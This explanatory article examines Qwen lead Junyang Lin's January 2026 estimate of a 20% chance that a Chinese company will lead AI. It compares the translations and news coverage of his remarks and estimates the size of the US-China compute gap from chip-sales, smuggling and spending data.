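# Junyang Lin's January 2026 remarks on the US-China AI gap

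## Lin, Qwen and the January 2026 summit

Junyang Lin (Lin Junyang in Chinese name order) is a Chinese AI researcher. Until March 2026 he led the technical work on Qwen, the family of AI models that the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba develops. At a summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026, he said there was about a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. The first reason he gave was that American companies had far more computing power and could devote much of it to research. Part of this claim can be checked against figures. Lin was also speaking as an employee of a company that builds models and rents out the machines they run on.

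### Lin's career and the Qwen models

Lin, born in 1993, took a first degree in English and then studied foreign and applied linguistics at Peking University, according to Caixin's *In Profile* (2026), and gradually moved toward computing as a graduate student. In 2019 he joined Alibaba's research institute, Damo Academy, as an algorithm engineer. His early work there included KOBE, a system that wrote personalised product descriptions for the shopping site Taobao, according to AI Engineer's conference biography, *Junyang Lin*.

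Late in 2022 Alibaba merged Damo's language and vision teams into its cloud business as Tongyi Lab and made Lin head of the Qwen project. Cheng writes in *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* that Lin took over in 2022 after his predecessor, Zhou Chang, had left, but Caixin reports that Zhou left in 2024, so the two probably overlapped. In 2025 Alibaba promoted Lin, then 32, to P10, one of its highest technical ranks.

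His authority had limits. Insiders told Caixin that Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, was more responsible than Lin for the decision to give models away. In the English version of the January panel printed in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, Lin said that in theory he could not comment on company strategy. He seems to have worked within Alibaba's allocation of chips without having the final say over it. He knew the Chinese side of the comparison first-hand and the American side from visits and conversations, and he had just returned from the San Francisco Bay Area when he spoke.

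A Qwen model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn a request into text, code or images. Most Qwen models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the parameters and run the model. Alibaba launched the family in April 2023 and began releasing parameters that August. By the time of the summit, it had released nearly 400 models, and outside developers had built more than 180,000 variants on them, according to the Hangzhou government's *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in August that Qwen had passed 460 open models and had drawn more than 3 billion downloads in six months.

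Downloads show how widely developers use a model, but they are poor evidence of whether it is among the most capable in the world, since a small model that runs on a phone may be downloaded many times. Alibaba also keeps some of its strongest models closed and sells access to them through its cloud. Cheng writes that the cloud unit's commercial plans depend on these flagships.

The group that develops Qwen is small. Cheng puts the core team at slightly more than 100 people, or a few hundred with the other Tongyi Lab teams included. Seed, the unit that trains models for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reportedly has close to 2,000. It is probably fairer to compare Seed with the few hundred, because Alibaba's core team relies on the other Tongyi Lab teams, but Seed is still several times larger. Qwen insiders also told Cheng's colleagues that limited computing capacity had long slowed their work.

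### Compute, and how to count it

In AI, compute means the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that companies use to build and run models. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published by the research group Epoch AI in the week of the summit, estimates that the world's cumulative stock equals more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running that hardware takes over 10 gigawatts of electricity, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

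The 15 million figure is in H100-equivalents, a unit that allows different chips to be added together. Companies use chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and others, and a plain count would treat weak and strong chips alike. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines a chip's H100-equivalent as the peak number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second, divided by the same figure for an H100 (8-bit numbers are short, low-precision numbers that suit AI work). A thousand chips with half the H100's peak speed therefore count as 500 H100-equivalents. Because the unit measures peak speed, two fleets with the same total can still differ in useful output if slow memory or poor software holds one of them back.

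Lin spoke of an American lead in compute of "one to two orders of magnitude", which means anything from ten to a hundred times as much. The two ends of that range describe very different situations. At the summit, Tang Jie, the chief scientist of the Beijing AI company Zhipu, used the same scale to describe the gap between industry and universities. According to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, he said that a year or two earlier industry had ten thousand AI chips where a university had one or none, a gap of four orders of magnitude. By early 2026 he thought the gap might be tenfold, or one order of magnitude.

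Companies spend compute in two main ways. One is training, the computation that produces a model. This includes many trial runs, because researchers test ideas before committing to a full-sized model. Lin said in his keynote that in 2023 his team lacked the resources to run every experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters, so it tested ideas on one with 1.8 billion. The smaller model needs about a quarter of the computation for the same amount of training text. The team later released the smaller model after a junior colleague pointed out that students with few chips could use it to finish their degrees.

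Inference is the computation a finished model does each time it answers a user. Alibaba said in TechNode's *Alibaba unifies AI branding under Qwen* (2026) that people placed nearly 200 million orders through the Qwen app over the Lunar New Year holiday of 2026, each with a single sentence. Every order required inference. A laboratory can postpone a training run for a month, but it has to answer customers right away. People who download an open-weight model normally run it on their own or rented machines, so Qwen's billions of downloads don't automatically add to the load on Alibaba's chips, as its app and cloud customers do.

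US export controls restrict the sale to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The rules vary by chip model and change over time. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that vetted Chinese buyers could have Nvidia's H200 in exchange for a cut of the sales, but it continued to withhold the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, the German broadcaster DW reported. In November 2023, Alibaba had blamed the controls when it dropped a plan to spin off its cloud unit, and warned that they might harm its ability to serve customers, according to Fortune (2024).

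### One pool of chips, several claims on it

Qwen is part of that cloud unit. Alibaba Cloud rents servers and software to other companies, and its revenue grew 34% in the quarter to September 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba’s AI Arm Surges 34% Though Big Spending Hits Profit* (2025). Lin's team has a wealthy parent with its own data centres. But the team must share those data centres with Alibaba Cloud's customers, and a server rented to a bank or a start-up cannot train the next Qwen model at the same time.

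Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, described the competing uses for the company's servers on an earnings call in November 2025. In VectorShift's transcript, he says that Alibaba rents some servers to customers who train or run models. It keeps others for inference on Bailian, its platform for selling access to models, and for its own products, including Taobao, the Amap mapping service and the Qwen app. Asked to rank these uses, Wu put training Alibaba's own models first and inference on Bailian second. In The Low Down's translation, inference for internal applications and for other outside customers ranked lower. Among those outside customers, those that also bought storage and data services would come ahead of those that only wanted to rent chips.

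On paper, then, Lin's team had first claim on the chips. But Wu didn't say what share each team received, and Lin's could still have received a small portion if its agreed needs were modest and everyone else's were huge. Wu also said that Alibaba was bringing new servers online far more slowly than orders were arriving. The shortage had not eased by March 2026. According to TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud raises AI computing and storage prices by up to 34%* (2026), Alibaba Cloud raised some AI prices by up to 34% that month and moved part of its limited AI capacity toward services that charge by the token, a small fragment of text that providers use as a unit for measuring usage. Qwen staff also asked management that month why outsiders could easily buy Alibaba's computing power while internal teams went short.

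For the same reason, a company's chip holdings alone are weak evidence about its research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the compute that a developer uses for research, training and inference from the compute that a company owns. The two amounts may be close for a firm that only builds models, but they can differ widely for a cloud provider like Alibaba.

### The summit and the week around it

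Two Chinese AI companies listed in Hong Kong the week Lin spoke, and both saw their shares rise on the first day. Zhipu listed on Thursday 8 January after an offering that raised HK$4.35 billion (US$558 million), as AFP reported in The Star's *Startups go public in litmus test for Chinese AI* (2026). Its shares rose more than 13% that day, which valued the company at about HK$57.89 billion. Wang (2026), in *AI large-model company Zhipu gains more than 13% in HK debut*, called it the first major Chinese generative-AI start-up to go public. MiniMax, a rival, followed on Friday. It raised HK$4.8 billion at HK$165 a share and closed its first day at HK$345, a gain of about 109%, according to RTHK's *MiniMax share price doubles on Hong Kong debut* (2026).

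The enthusiasm lasted at least until April, when Zhipu's shares stood more than 570% above their offer price and MiniMax's more than 470%, according to Fortune (2026). Both companies were making heavy losses, and both stocks could move by a tenth or more in a single session. The gains are consistent with a low estimate of China's chances, because investors can profit from a company that never leads the world, and many evidently expected to.

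The AGI-Next summit took place on the Saturday at Tsinghua University in Beijing. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) Tsinghua hosted it with Zhipu, a company that grew out of the university's research in 2019. A Tsinghua laboratory for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build their products, initiated the summit. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and Zhipu's chief scientist, convened the event and spoke at it, while also representing Zhipu, which had listed on the stock exchange two days earlier.

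Tang, Lin and Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, gave talks. DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models had startled the industry a year earlier, did not attend; ChinaTalk attributed its absence to work on a new model. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reports that the speakers broadly agreed that chatbots were nearing their limits and that the next step was agents, which carry out long tasks without constant instruction. Tang also warned that the gap with the United States might still be widening. He argued that American companies keep most of their best models closed, so Chinese developers' success among open models could lead them to overestimate their position.

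After the talks, Li Guangmi moderated a panel discussion with Tang, Lin, Yao Shunyu and Yang Qiang. Yao, who joined by video, had worked at OpenAI and was making his first public appearance as a senior AI scientist at the Chinese internet company Tencent. Yang, of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, is a founder of federated learning, a way for several institutions to train a model together without handing over their data. He was the only panelist who came purely as an academic, while the other three worked for competing companies that build large models.

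Li asked them about specialisation among AI companies, what might follow current training methods, agents and, finally, the future of Chinese AI. He asked how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be a Chinese team in three to five years, and what would have to happen first. Yao answered before Lin and thought the probability was quite high.

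## What Lin said and how it was reported

Li then asked Lin about the probability and the challenges. Three English transcripts give his reply at length, though none is word for word. ChinaTalk translated a Chinese transcript by Cyber Zen Heart, a technology influencer account, and cut the day's discussion to about half its length. Geopolitechs published a much terser version of the panel. The third, Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026), reads like a machine translation of a transcript by the Chinese outlet Quantum Bit. It quotes Lin comparing "the number of computers" in the two countries, where he evidently meant compute.

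### The answer in order

Lin first objected that this was "a dangerous question", in ChinaTalk's translation, and said that in theory nobody should pour cold water over everything on such an occasion. Geopolitechs has the milder "tough question", and Wallstreetcn omits the remark. Lin then offered to describe some differences he had felt between China and the United States.

His first example was compute. He said the American total might be one to two orders of magnitude larger, and that OpenAI and others put a huge amount of theirs into next-generation research. Delivery, meaning meeting obligations to customers and users, took up the vast majority of the compute on his own side. These two disadvantages multiply, so a country with a tenth of the compute that gives research a fifth as large a share of it would have a fiftieth of the research compute.

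It isn't entirely clear whom Lin meant by "we". The first comparison must be between countries, since he set "ours" against American compute. The remark about delivery could describe Qwen, Alibaba or Chinese laboratories in general, and Alibaba was the only one he knew first-hand. Tang Jie, speaking later on the panel, took the remark to be about Lin himself. He said that Lin was still busy with delivery work and should have more room for creative work.

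Lin then asked whether innovation comes from the rich or the poor. He said he and his colleagues sometimes felt the rich wasted GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, on training that turned out to be useless. In his view, a poor laboratory has to fit its algorithms and computing infrastructure closely to each other, while a very rich one has little incentive to do so.

Lin then wondered whether the next generation of models and chips could be designed together. Yao had already named lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, as one of China's bottlenecks. Lin recalled that Alibaba's chip team had come to him in 2021. The team needed three years to bring out a chip, so it had to guess what kind of model the chip would run. It asked him whether large models would still be Transformers in three years, and whether they would still be multimodal, able to handle images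 or sound as well as text. (The Transformer is the neural-network design behind most large language models.) Lin answered that he didn't know whether he would still be at Alibaba by then. Models kept both features, and he said he deeply regretted not pushing the chip team harder. Neither side had understood the other's explanations, and he asked whether the chance might come again.

Lin ended by discussing attitudes to risk. He said wealthy Americans had kept investing in early electric cars despite leaking roofs and fatal accidents, whereas wealthy Chinese people preferred safe things. But his team included many people born after 2000, and he felt that people were becoming more willing to take risks. He said innovation might follow if the business environment also improved, and that the probability "isn't very large, but it is real."

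When Li asked for a number, Lin checked that he meant a percentage and then put the chance at 20%. He added that this was already very optimistic because of the many historical factors at play, which he didn't list. Geopolitechs translates the phrase as a "historical head start", which would make it a point about America's earlier lead, but ChinaTalk's broader wording could cover almost anything in his answer.

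ChinaTalk's version stops there. In Geopolitechs, Li also asks whether Lin is afraid of the widening compute gap. Lin replies that nobody in the field can allow themselves to be afraid and that he and his colleagues are lucky to be part of it. He says he could accept not being the best in the world if his models were valuable to society. Wallstreetcn has much the same passage without the question.

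### Short of money or short of chips

The translations differed most in how Lin described his own side. Reuters's *China is closing in on US technology lead despite constraints*, published the same day under Chen's byline, quoted him as saying that "we" were "relatively strapped for cash". Bloomberg's version, which reached many readers through Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026), did not mention money. Neither did CNN's version, in Liu's *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. The website OODA Loop carried an excerpt from another news report, which gives the estimate but not this phrase.

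| Version | Lin's description of his own side | The chance he gave |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | "relatively constrained" | 20% |
| Wallstreetcn, transcript | "relatively constrained" | about 20% |
| Geopolitechs | "barely keeping up with daily delivery" | 20% |
| Chen, for Reuters | "relatively strapped for cash" | no figure |
| Business Today, relaying Bloomberg | "stretched thin" | less than 20% |
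| Liu, for CNN | "relatively stretched thin" | below 20% |
| OODA Loop, excerpt | no equivalent | less than 20% |

None of these versions includes the original Chinese. Four of them use the word "relatively", so the translators were probably all translating the same short phrase. It may have been *zhuō jīn jiàn zhǒu*, a common idiom for being short of money or anything else. It literally describes someone who tugs a jacket closed and bares their elbows. If Lin used it, "strapped for cash" and "stretched thin" are both defensible translations of the idiom alone, and only the context can show what he was short of.

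The context suggests that Lin meant compute rather than cash. CNN's quotation ends at the phrase, but in the other versions that include it, Lin immediately adds that delivery consumes most of the computing resources. Even Reuters, which mentions cash in one clause, has "computer infrastructure" in the next. Just before the phrase, ChinaTalk and Wallstreetcn both have American companies putting *compute* into research, while Chen has them "investing heavily" in it, which an English reader will take to mean money. Just after the phrase, Lin compares rich and poor, and the rich waste GPUs. Lin was using wealth as a figure of speech for chips, and Reuters seems to have taken it literally. The South African site TechCentral then used "Strapped for cash" as a subheading in its copy of the story.

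The difference matters because the two shortages have different remedies. A company that lacks money can try to raise it, as Zhipu and MiniMax had just done in Hong Kong, and Lin's employer wasn't poor. A company that lacks chips may have the money and still be unable to buy enough of them. Money also matters because compute is expensive, and Liu cites experts who name both limited capital and restricted access to chips. Lin himself said that too little compute remained for research after delivery, but he didn't say why the total was so small.

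Lin also seems to have hedged more than some English versions suggest. ChinaTalk states as fact that delivery consumes the vast majority of compute, but in Wallstreetcn's transcript it "may already occupy" that much, and Reuters uses "likely". Both qualifiers probably reflect one in the Chinese. His statement is more safely read as an insider's impression than as a figure from Alibaba's accounts.

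### 20% or below 20%

The transcripts all give the figure as 20% or about 20%. The news reports that include a figure all put it lower, and CNN directly quotes Lin as saying "Below 20 percent."

Lin may have said 20% and called it very optimistic, leaving reporters to infer that his real estimate was lower. Or he may have said something like "within 20%", which the transcribers tidied up. Wallstreetcn gives the second explanation some support, because its summary says "within 20%" while the transcript beneath it says "about 20%". The CNN quotation also continues with nearly the same sentence as ChinaTalk's, that 20% is already very optimistic, so Liu was probably working from a recording or a close transcript.

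The transcripts aren't fully reliable either, since their editors plainly reworked this exchange. Wallstreetcn drops Li's two requests for a number, and Geopolitechs turns the first into a rhetorical question that Lin asks himself. ChinaTalk, however, keeps the awkward back-and-forth about whether Li wanted a percentage, which a heavy editor would probably cut. Its version also comes from a different Chinese outlet than Wallstreetcn's, though both outlets could have started from the same recording. On balance, it is somewhat more likely that Lin said 20%, but CNN's quotation is too direct to dismiss.

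Lin regarded 20% as generous in both versions, so "20% at most" is a fair statement of his view. He came up with the number on the spot, after checking that Li wanted a percentage, so the difference between 20% and, say, 17% means little.

Accounts also differ on what the 20% refers to. In Wallstreetcn's transcript, Lin says that some innovation is possible, that the probability isn't high, and that it is about 20%, which on its own could mean a 20% chance of Chinese innovation. ChinaTalk's fuller version rules out that reading, because Li restates the question about the leading company immediately before Lin answers. The ambiguity may explain why some accounts describe a narrower event. According to Business Today, Bloomberg reported the odds of a Chinese company "leapfrogging" OpenAI or Anthropic "through fundamental breakthroughs". Wallstreetcn's summary applies the 20% to leadership in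 new paradigms, meaning new basic approaches to AI. Li's question also allowed for a Chinese company to take the lead by executing known methods better than anyone else.

### What changed in the retelling

News outlets ran nearly opposite headlines about the panel within two days. Reuters reported on Saturday that China was closing in on the American lead. Its story opened with risk-taking and innovation, quoted Yao's optimism and left out Lin's number. On Sunday, Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reported that some of China's top minds in AI saw only a slim chance of catching up.

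"Catching up" is easier than what Li asked about. He asked whether the world's leading AI company would be Chinese, which requires a Chinese company to be ahead of every American one, not just level with them. A company that is behind has to catch up before it can lead, so the chance of catching up must be at least as high as the chance of leading, and could be much higher. Lin might have given 50% for a Chinese company drawing level at some point and still given 20% for one being in front, but nobody on the panel asked him. The excerpt on OODA Loop also conflates the two. It opens with a China that is "unlikely to catch up" and then gives Lin's figure as the chance that a Chinese company would surpass its American rivals.

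Some reports also attributed the estimate to people other than Lin. Semafor attributed the warning to officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu, although Tencent's Yao had called the probability of a Chinese leader quite high. Wallstreetcn wrote of "several core figures" and an industry consensus. In the transcripts, only Lin gives the 20% estimate. Tang shared his worry about the gap but gave no number.

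As Lin's estimate spread, reports gave fewer of his reasons for it. The report that OODA Loop excerpted put the chance below 20% "due to" America's larger computational resources. Lin had introduced compute with "for example", treated how it is used as a further difference, talked at some length about risk, and then cited historical factors when he gave the number. He mentioned compute first and clearly thought it important, but the transcripts don't support the claim that he would have raised his estimate to even odds if Alibaba had had all the chips it wanted.

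The largest addition to Lin's remarks in the coverage was export controls. According to Business Today's headline, Lin explained why US export controls give America an edge. Semafor reported that the Chinese speakers as a group cited the controls as constraints on innovation. But Lin's answer doesn't mention them in any of the three transcripts, and in Business Today's own article they appear only in the reporter's sentences. The closest he came was repeating Yao's reference to lithography machines. The reporters had good reason to mention the controls, since readers need to know why a rich Chinese company can't simply buy more of the best chips. Liu handles this more carefully, quoting Lin on compute and then describing the controls in a separate paragraph. Combining the two makes Lin appear to blame Washington for the shortage, when he didn't say what caused it.

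Some of Lin's hopeful remarks also changed in the reporting. Chen reported him as saying that limited resources had spurred Chinese researchers to innovate, particularly by designing algorithms and hardware together, which let them run large models on cheap machines. In the transcripts, Lin makes a similar point, that scarcity forces laboratories to tune their algorithms and infrastructure together. But he describes designing a model and a chip together as a hope, and his one example is Alibaba's failure to do it in 2021.

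### Was Lin lobbying for Nvidia chips?

Semafor reported one unnamed China technology analyst's suggestion that the speakers might be trying to persuade Beijing to allow purchases of Nvidia's H200. The timing made this plausible. Washington had already agreed to sales, but Beijing was pushing companies toward Chinese chips and had not yet approved the imports, though it was reportedly about to. A complaint about scarce compute, made in Beijing by a senior employee of a likely buyer, could have strengthened the case for approval.

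People on the stage did ask for help. Tang referred to Lin's delivery burden and said the government might be able to help give people like him more time for real innovation. Li closed the panel by calling for more capital and compute, so that young researchers could use GPUs for three to five years. Neither named the H200 in the transcripts, and Li's call for more compute could equally have meant subsidies or Chinese chips. Still, it is reasonable to think that some speakers hoped officials were listening.

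Lin's remarks don't fit this theory well. He called the question dangerous and gave his number only after Li asked for it again. Someone who had come to argue for imports would presumably have welcomed the question. Lin could have said that Qwen's next model depended on better chips and that approval would supply them, but he didn't. He also spent much of his answer on the possible benefits of scarcity and on designing models together with chips. An official who wanted Alibaba to rely on Chinese hardware could have quoted that part approvingly.

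None of this is conclusive, since a cautious person might lobby by hinting, feign reluctance, and add some optimism to avoid sounding disloyal. But the estimate also worked against the interests of Alibaba, whose cloud business sells Qwen models to companies that would rather buy from a future leader. The simplest explanation is that Li asked an awkward question twice and Lin answered candidly. If Lin did have the H200 in mind, that would be a reason to suspect him of exaggerating the shortage, but his claims about compute would still need checking against the figures.

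## How large the compute gap is

Lin's estimate that the United States has one to two orders of magnitude more compute than China is accurate only at its lower end. At the end of 2025, the United States had roughly five to fourteen times as much compute as China, depending mostly on which chips count as Chinese. The best single estimate is about seven times. The gap reaches a factor of a hundred only in narrower comparisons, such as between OpenAI's compute and that of a small Chinese lab.

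### How researchers estimate compute

Most estimates start from chip sales. Epoch AI uses earnings reports, other company disclosures and analysts' coverage to estimate how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered. The count leaves out smaller makers, and Epoch AI notes that buyers need time to install the chips they receive. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The total of more than 15 million from the week of the summit probably reflects sales up to about September 2025.

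When a company discloses its power capacity, researchers can estimate its compute from that instead. OpenAI reported that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts, so 1.9 gigawatts would run 1.3 million of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but has 2.5 times the peak speed, so the same power running only GB200s would equal 2.3 million H100s. OpenAI has both kinds, and Epoch AI infers the mix from what Nvidia was selling while OpenAI expanded. It estimates the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. It checks this against OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion, which would rent about 1.64 million at the going price of a chip-hour.

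Few Chinese sites come with such disclosures, so analysts sometimes turn to satellite images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses them to estimate the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. It estimates power from the cooling equipment, treats a building as operational once the images show its fans turning, and assumes the site held the Huawei chips available at the time. Its estimate for August 2026 is 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 480 per megawatt. OpenAI gets about 890 per megawatt, so comparing electricity alone would make the Huawei site look nearly twice as strong as it is.

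The Chinese figures are much less certain than the American ones. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who charted Epoch AI's data on large computing clusters, warned that the Chinese figures cover only verified systems and are best read as lower bounds.

### The ratio between the countries

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71% of the world's AI compute, or about 14.2 million H100-equivalents. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5%, or a little more than 1 million. The five US companies would then own about fourteen times as much compute as Chinese companies, which would support Lin's claim.

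But this count of Chinese compute excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's compute. Including them would raise China's total to about 2 million and lower the ratio to about seven. The estimate scales up known cases to allow for undetected ones, and its 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The American companies would have about ten times China's compute at the low end of that interval and about five times at the high end.

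The American total is also incomplete, because it covers only the five largest American owners. Counting all compute that China doesn't own as American would give a ratio of only nine, and even that overstates the American share, because Europe, the Gulf and others own some of it. A ratio of a hundred would require China to have fewer than 200,000 H100-equivalents, but Huawei's main 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, alone accounts for more than twice that.

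Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production figures to work out where chips had ended up, whereas the earlier figures measure who owns them. An American company's data centre in Malaysia counts toward the earlier 71% but not the 72%. Both estimates put US compute at about seven times China's, which is reassuring, though Epoch AI produced both and they probably share some data.

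### ChinaTalk's higher estimate

ChinaTalk, the newsletter that translated the panel, also tried to measure China's compute, and its figure is higher. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria counts the supply of chips and arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. He adds up four sources:

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
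|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips used remotely, mostly abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

Zakaria and Epoch AI disagree less than their totals suggest. Without the last row, Zakaria's count comes to about 1.8 million, slightly below the 2 million that Epoch's smuggling estimate implies. He counts fewer smuggled chips than Epoch but includes about 200,000 H100-equivalents from Chinese makers that Epoch's sales data omit, among them Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head. The two counts are only partly independent, because he uses Epoch's data for Nvidia's and Huawei's chips.

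Most of the difference therefore comes from chips that Chinese companies rent, and whether to include them depends on the question. They add to what Chinese laboratories can do today, but others own and control them, and a change in the rules could cut off access. They are also the least certain part of Zakaria's total. If they count as Chinese, any that belong to the five American companies should be subtracted from the American total. If a million of them do, the totals would be 13.2 million American chips and 2.8 million Chinese, a ratio of just under five.

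In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino estimated China's computing power from demand. He calculated that Chinese chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses require 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. He assumed that chips serving users are busy 55% of the time, which raises the number needed to 431,000. Training adds 128,000, which he estimated from DeepSeek's published account of one training run and guesses about how many such runs other laboratories do. The total is about 558,000. He then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at a given moment, which implies that it has bought 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

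The two articles reached almost the same number independently, but this is weaker support than it looks. Corvino's result depends heavily on the 20%, which he took from conversations and common estimates. At 30% the result falls to 1.9 million, and at 10% it rises to 5.6 million. He also seems to count idle time twice in the last step, because the 558,000 he divides by the share of chips that are working already includes chips waiting for work. The chips running would be the 237,000 plus about 34,000 for training averaged over the year, and dividing that total by 20% gives about 1.4 million. If he meant the 20% as the share of chips installed and in service, which he may have, his original calculation holds.

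One of Zakaria's readers pointed to an official speech that put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second) at the end of 2025. An H100 can do about two petaflops with 8-bit numbers and one with 16-bit numbers, so the official total would equal 0.8 million or 1.6 million H100s, depending on which format the speech used. The higher figure is close to what both Epoch AI and Zakaria find inside China, and neither figure supports a US-to-China ratio near 100.

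### Peak speed and useful work

All these ratios compare chips at their peak speed. Huawei's chips fall further behind in training, because large runs require thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, and delays and failures waste time. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has about five times the raw speed of Huawei's Ascend 950DT but is eight to ten times as fast in training. If Huawei's roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents can do only as much training as about 350,000 H100s, the US-China ratio rises from about seven to between eight and nine.

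For inference, the adjustment narrows the gap instead. Answering users often depends more on how fast a chip can read from memory, and Cunningham puts the GB300's advantage in memory speed at only about three to one. China also bought nearly 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export controls. Each counts as only 15% of an H100 in China's total, although ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for inference. Counting each H20 as a full H100 would add nearly 1.3 million to that total, though a fair comparison would also re-rate the American chips.

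### The ratio between companies

Lin compared the countries' compute but went on to name OpenAI, and a comparison between companies looks worse for China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American laboratories were using in December 2025. Much of it they rented or drew from a parent company:

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents, central estimate | 90% interval |
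|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI alone was using nearly as much as the 2 million or so inside China. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites a similar estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. The five laboratories together had about 6.1 million, or two to three times the Chinese total. The Chinese total also has to cover online shops, surveillance and cloud customers as well as laboratories.

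Zhipu and MiniMax had to publish their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong, which allows a direct comparison of their spending with that of American laboratories. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax spent $180 million on compute in the first nine months of 2025, and Zhipu $192 million in the first six. At that pace, they would have spent about $624 million combined over the full year. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion, about 11 times as much. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion, 26 times the two Chinese laboratories' combined total and nearly 70 times MiniMax's.

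The gap in compute may be wider than the gap in spending. Nvidia's B300 gives about 3.4 times as much peak computation per dollar as Huawei's 950DT, according to Epoch AI, which had to assume a price for the Huawei chip. A lab using Chinese chips would therefore get less computation for its money. However, rental prices vary, and OpenAI's cloud bill may include more than chips.

DeepSeek appears to come closest to a hundredfold gap. According to a leaked transcript, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he equated to 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. Cunningham finds the conversion reasonable for inference. In peak speed, 4,000 B-series chips equal about 10,000 H100s, and OpenAI had over 170 times that capacity at the end of 2025. But DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips, which it still seems to reserve for its most important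 training runs. The gap with OpenAI would exceed a hundredfold only if DeepSeek's total fleet were below about 17,000 H100-equivalents.

Alibaba and ByteDance are the Chinese companies best placed to compete on compute, but they are the hardest to assess. Epoch AI groups all Chinese owners together, and ChinaTalk gives no total for either company. The largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses with the American cloud company Oracle.

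The national figures still help limit the range of estimates for Alibaba's compute. Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents. With a tenth of that, Alibaba would have 500,000, or a quarter of all the compute in China, so a tenfold gap is plausible and the real one may be larger. A hundredfold gap would leave Alibaba with 50,000. Its chip unit alone has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, equivalent to about 70,000 H100s. Some went to outside customers, but Alibaba also bought Nvidia chips for years, so a hundredfold gap is very unlikely. If Lin meant a factor of a hundred, he may have been thinking of his own team's share of Alibaba's compute rather than the company's total.

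### Changes during 2026

The gap has probably widened since Lin spoke. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than all the major designers combined had sold by the end of 2025. It expects Huawei to produce 880,000, about 26 times fewer. Google's supply of chips is growing quickly too. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. China had about that many in total at the start of the year.

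A hundredfold gap is most realistic for new production. Huawei's 2026 output depends partly on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory chips. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In an article in favor of keeping export controls, the Council on Foreign Relations says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. That implies a starting gap of more than 200-fold, well above Epoch's figure for 2026.

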